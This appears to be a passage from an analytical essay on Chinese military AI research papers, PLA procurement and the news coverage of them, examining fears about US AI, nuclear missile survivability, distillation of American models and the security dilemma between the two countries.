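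The Baidu story was also roughly right about the PLA's direction. In *Artificial Eyes*, a later study, the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely adapted foreign and Chinese LLMs for intelligence work, and that the PLA had likely bought generative AI for the same purpose. These findings do not confirm the story's account of Sun's laboratory.

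Among the stories with Chen's confirmed byline, the one about the AI commander is more careful than the one about radar. Chen put the most important qualification in the first two sentences, that AI is banned from command and the program is confined to a laboratory. The radar story, with its "cannot be jammed" headline, is closer to what Wang complains of.

Reuters has done more with the same kind of source. In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The reporters identified the model behind the researchers' military chatbot, ChatBIT, as an early version of Llama, from the American company Meta, and explained that the team had tuned it to answer military questions. They also printed Meta's response that the PLA had no authorisation to use Llama, and a comment from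 the Pentagon.

The SCMP's story on Ernie also includes a response from Baidu, but Baidu gave it the day after the story was published. If the newspaper had waited for the response, an editor would have had good reason to ask what the "physical link" was.

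## How much do the papers reveal about what China's military fears?

Even an accurate story about a single paper shows only what one team thought. Several researchers and journalists have tried to learn more by reading Chinese military texts in bulk, from a few dozen articles to thousands of procurement documents. Their work confirms that PLA researchers measure themselves against the United States and want to counter its strengths at sea and in space, as Chen's stories suggest. They also found fears that Chen's AI stories hardly mention, especially about China's nuclear missiles.

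### Falling behind the United States

For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng searched CNKI for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. He found 140, published between 1988 and 2022 and written mostly by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety mentioned the United States, which was named more often than all other countries combined. The earliest article already said China should feel "some sense of urgency" about American software for military decisions.

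Few Chinese authors took up the subject again until 2015, when interest began to revive in response to two American developments. In late 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, had announced the "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese analysts saw as a plan to use AI to keep America's military lead. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat a champion at the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote the most cited of the 140 articles, thought China could catch up in older technologies. But he warned that with AI, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first.

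Zeng concludes that the authors admired American AI and wanted to catch up with it, but said much less about overtaking it. Zeng acknowledges that the search terms favour enthusiasts, since people who write about "intelligent" warfare tend to believe in it.

CSET's study, Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), selected its articles differently. It reviewed 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Because those 59 were chosen for that reason, the more informative figure is their share of the total, 45 per cent. Twenty of the 59 came from PLA authors and 16 from the defence industry. The concerns in them included poor data, weak sensors, inadequate testing and communications that might fail in a hard war. Josh Baughman's *China's ChatGPT War* (2023) had already recorded the worry about coming second.

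Procurement documents are better evidence of what the military fears than papers are, because the military intends to pay for what it requests, while an author can call something a danger without committing to anything. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the documents with a language model, then read a large share of them and checked the Chinese originals.

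Many requests were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites, which fits Chen's stories about the submarine hunter and Starlink. The PLA also wanted software to help officers make decisions, partly because it doubts their ability to decide well unaided. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

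The requests are imperfect evidence of what China's military fears. Probasco and colleagues did not count them by type, so the emphasis on ships and satellites is their judgement. The budgets were mostly small and the deadlines often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers chose not to cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check them. Still, the military keeps asking for ways to find American submarines, so it is probably worried about them.

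### The nuclear missiles

The New York Times review that reported the fear for China's nuclear missiles came out on 23 November 2026. It covered more than 100 studies by civilian as well as military researchers. Its author, Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, also interviewed experts and former American officials, according to Stanciuc.

China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed. China relies on enough of its missiles surviving a first strike to hit back, so a modest improvement in an enemy's ability to find them could matter a great deal. Suppose China had 100 mobile missiles and the United States destroyed every one it found. If AI raised the share found from 50 to 90 per cent, 10 missiles would survive instead of 50.

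The researchers also worry about speed. Two of them, at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing, forecast that AI could help the United States cut its nuclear decision-making time from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the newspaper that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but he expected AI to shape all the information people use to make them.

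In *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, Noude (2026) points out that the review does not show that AI can already find the missiles, particularly mobile or hidden ones. The review also contains no official statement from Beijing, so it is good evidence that many researchers have this fear, but weaker evidence that China's leaders share it.

The fear is older than the current AI boom. The Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, cites a 2018 article in which Zhang Yan, of the National Defence University, warned that precise conventional weapons could threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. In an earlier study of 58 articles from 2016 to 2020, CSET found similar concerns that American AI might overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems and leave it less time to respond to an attack.

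Another analysis, from 2018, covered 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Jamestown Foundation reports that, unlike American military analysts, the Chinese writers worried mainly about failing to detect a real attack. A country with that worry has a reason to keep its missiles ready to launch quickly, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree in their RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. They reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025 and found little discussion of the risk that AI might escalate a conflict. The difference probably comes from their sources, because their 16 journals include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where engineers write about making systems work. Wang and colleagues also suggest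 that the PLA may keep sensitive topics for classified journals or leave them to civilians.

Chen draws on much the same kind of engineering literature. A paper about sonar buoys, for example, is unlikely to discuss nuclear retaliation, which would explain why the nuclear fear barely appears in Chen's AI stories.

### Machines they do not trust

Chen's story about the AI commander confined to a laboratory gives one accurate impression, that many Chinese military researchers distrust AI. The researchers in Bresnick's sample feared that unreliable systems might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on their own side. Wang and colleagues found concern about hallucinations, hidden backdoors, and fake signals or maps that an enemy could use to deceive the PLA's AI. Some writers also feared "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the options the software selects.

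However, distrust has not stopped PLA researchers from using American models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for a report that AsiaOne republished as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more military-linked cases. Many of the researchers trained smaller models on the output of stronger ones, a technique called distillation.

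Researchers at a PLA unit in Beijing considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, but they evidently trusted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 enough to use it in training their own. They had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. The paper appeared in *Command Control & Simulation*, a journal that several of the SCMP's stories have drawn on.

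Papers like this also lag behind the technology. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, estimates that one to two years pass between the work and its publication, so the experiments involved the leading models of 2023 and 2024. A news story about a new paper on American AI may therefore describe a reaction to a model that Americans no longer use.

Worry about ideological control is harder to find in the engineering journals and Chen's stories than in the military press or Zeng's other article, *ChatGPT as a security threat*. In *A Reshaped World?*, civilian scholars at Huaqiao University also linked leadership in AI to the control of information.

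Yet Wang and colleagues found no PLA journal article or report devoted to making AI "politically reliable". Other parts of the Chinese government had meanwhile written rules for AI-generated content, including penalties for output that defames the PLA. The PLA may assume that any AI it gets will have the right politics. Political officers and regulators worry about what a chatbot might persuade people to believe, while engineers worry about whether it works, so a reporter who mostly reads engineers' papers will mostly find technical concerns.

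### Why publish a fear?

The simplest explanation is that the authors mean what they write. Bresnick argues that they are unlikely to deliberately misrepresent technology, because they write mainly for other Chinese defence experts. Those readers could presumably spot a fake problem more easily than a foreign journalist.

A sincere author can still be badly informed. In *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article* (2024), Gregory Kulacki, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, recalls a Chinese colleague at a nuclear weapons laboratory telling him, "People who know don't publish, and people who publish don't know." This is a good warning about papers on nuclear strategy, but it is too sweeping for a paper in which engineers describe their own radar. Authors also censor themselves, so Bresnick treated even a mild recommendation that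 the PLA should improve something as a sign that the author thought the PLA was weak in that area.

Ambition is another motive. In the 58 articles CSET studied, experts frequently used the gap with the United States to justify more research and investment in military AI. One of Zeng's authors, Wang Li, wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up" and should vigorously develop such research. Wang worked for the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state company that does defence research. Engineers also have to explain why their papers deserve publication, and they can do so by pointing to a dangerous American weapon.

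Authors who argue against their own interest in funding deserve more weight. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, two of the few sceptics in Zeng's sample, warned that introducing AI could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", which seems unlikely to have helped them win grants. Most other papers probably reflect both fear and a wish for funding, since people tend to choose work they think is important and then ask someone to fund it.

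### A message to Washington?

A third possibility is that the PLA publishes some papers for Americans to read. RUSI makes the best case for this in its analysis of the war game the SCMP reported in January 2025. CETC's 15th Research Institute simulated ten stealthy American Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs) attacking a Chinese destroyer. Chinese jamming disabled the missiles' radar and satellite navigation, but their heat-seeking sensors guided them to the ship.

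The researchers' account of the defeat also boasts about Chinese capabilities. The LRASM's radar only receives signals, so a ship has no transmission to trace and must locate the missile very precisely to jam it. A ship that could locate it that precisely could also try to shoot it down. The researchers also claimed to have modelled the missile's flight in detail, although its exact specifications are secret. RUSI suggests that the PLA may have wanted Americans to doubt the weapon, much as the Soviet Union leaked technical data to strengthen critics of Ronald Reagan's missile shield. Publishing a defeat might also make Chinese war games seem more credible.

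CSET found independent evidence that the missile worries Chinese experts. The 58 articles it reviewed named the LRASM as one of the main reasons to fear American AI. But this finding is equally consistent with the paper being sincere and with it being a planned message.

RUSI also acknowledges a problem with its own theory, because if the PLA really had stolen or worked out the missile's secrets, it would do better to keep quiet and surprise the Americans in a war. RUSI's more ordinary explanation is that the paper may have been partly a sales pitch to the rest of the PLA, showing that the institute had dealt with the radar and that somebody else should deal with the heat-seeking sensor. The institute specialises in modelling, and its parent company works on radar and electronic warfare. The simulation tested jamming and left out the ship's guns and defensive missiles.

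The signalling theory also depends on how the paper reached foreign readers. RUSI says the researchers gave interviews to the SCMP, and presumes the state at least approved. If so, someone may have wanted an English-speaking audience. A Chinese-language journal alone would be a poor way to reach one, since a reporter would have to find the paper and keep the important part in the story.

Beijing has much better channels than these papers for sending messages to foreign governments. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) describes how China joined the United States in 2024 in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2025, a Chinese white paper returned to a broader promise of human control over "relevant weapon systems". Foreign governments notice changes like that. Chinese and American security experts also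 meet directly, in a dialogue that helps inform official talks, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Its members want both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network.

Some published papers are inconvenient for Beijing. China rejects American accusations about distillation, but its own military researchers describe the practice in print, and Cheung notes that such admissions undermine China's story of technological self-reliance. A government using these journals to send messages would be unlikely to choose that one. It would also be unlikely to send foreigners a message through a link that doesn't work outside mainland China, as in the Baidu case.

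Deliberate signalling is therefore the least likely explanation for most journal papers. Censors may allow a paper to be published even if nobody planned who would read it.

### How each side alarms the other

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to make itself safer make another feel less safe, and the second state's response then alarms the first. This can happen even if neither wants a war. Reports about what the other side is writing can make the dilemma worse by giving each side more reasons to expect an attack.

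If Chinese leaders fear that the United States could destroy their missiles in a first strike, for example, building about 320 missile silos in China's northern deserts is a sensible precaution. In Washington, the silos can look like preparation for aggression. In February 2024, The New York Times cited dozens of PLA reports and studies to suggest that Chinese strategists had begun to see nuclear weapons as a potential "sword" as well as a shield.

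Kulacki checked the Chinese sources named in the article and found little evidence of this. Two of the alarming sentences came from Chen Jiaqi, who worked with graduate students at what had been a logistics institute. Chen Jiaqi's two-page article mentioned nuclear weapons only in passing and appeared in a magazine beside a study of monitoring temperature and humidity in ordnance stores.

Kulacki worried that the newspaper's account would alarm American officials, who were then considering a larger nuclear force. A larger force would give Chinese researchers better reason to fear a first strike. Noude reports that the newspaper's 2026 review found that fear and suggested it could make China less willing to limit its own arsenal.

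Officials also have sources of alarm other than newspapers. *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, as saying in December 2026 that China's use of AI in its kill web was happening "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". Rounds presumably reached that view independently of Chen's *Terminator* comparison.

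CSET found that Chinese experts likewise tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and forces. CSET compared this to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles.

Their fears can also have a basis in fact. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) relays a CNN report whose sources said the United States had nearly attacked a Chinese ship it believed was carrying parts for nuclear weapons.

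ChatGPT set off a similar exchange. Zeng writes that the anxiety it caused in China also spurred work on Chinese models, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then alarmed the United States. Some Americans now cite the PLA's requests for AI to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, as in ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The American lead in chips already worries Beijing, according to Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security. Tighter limits would give Chinese engineers something new to cite when they write about falling behind.
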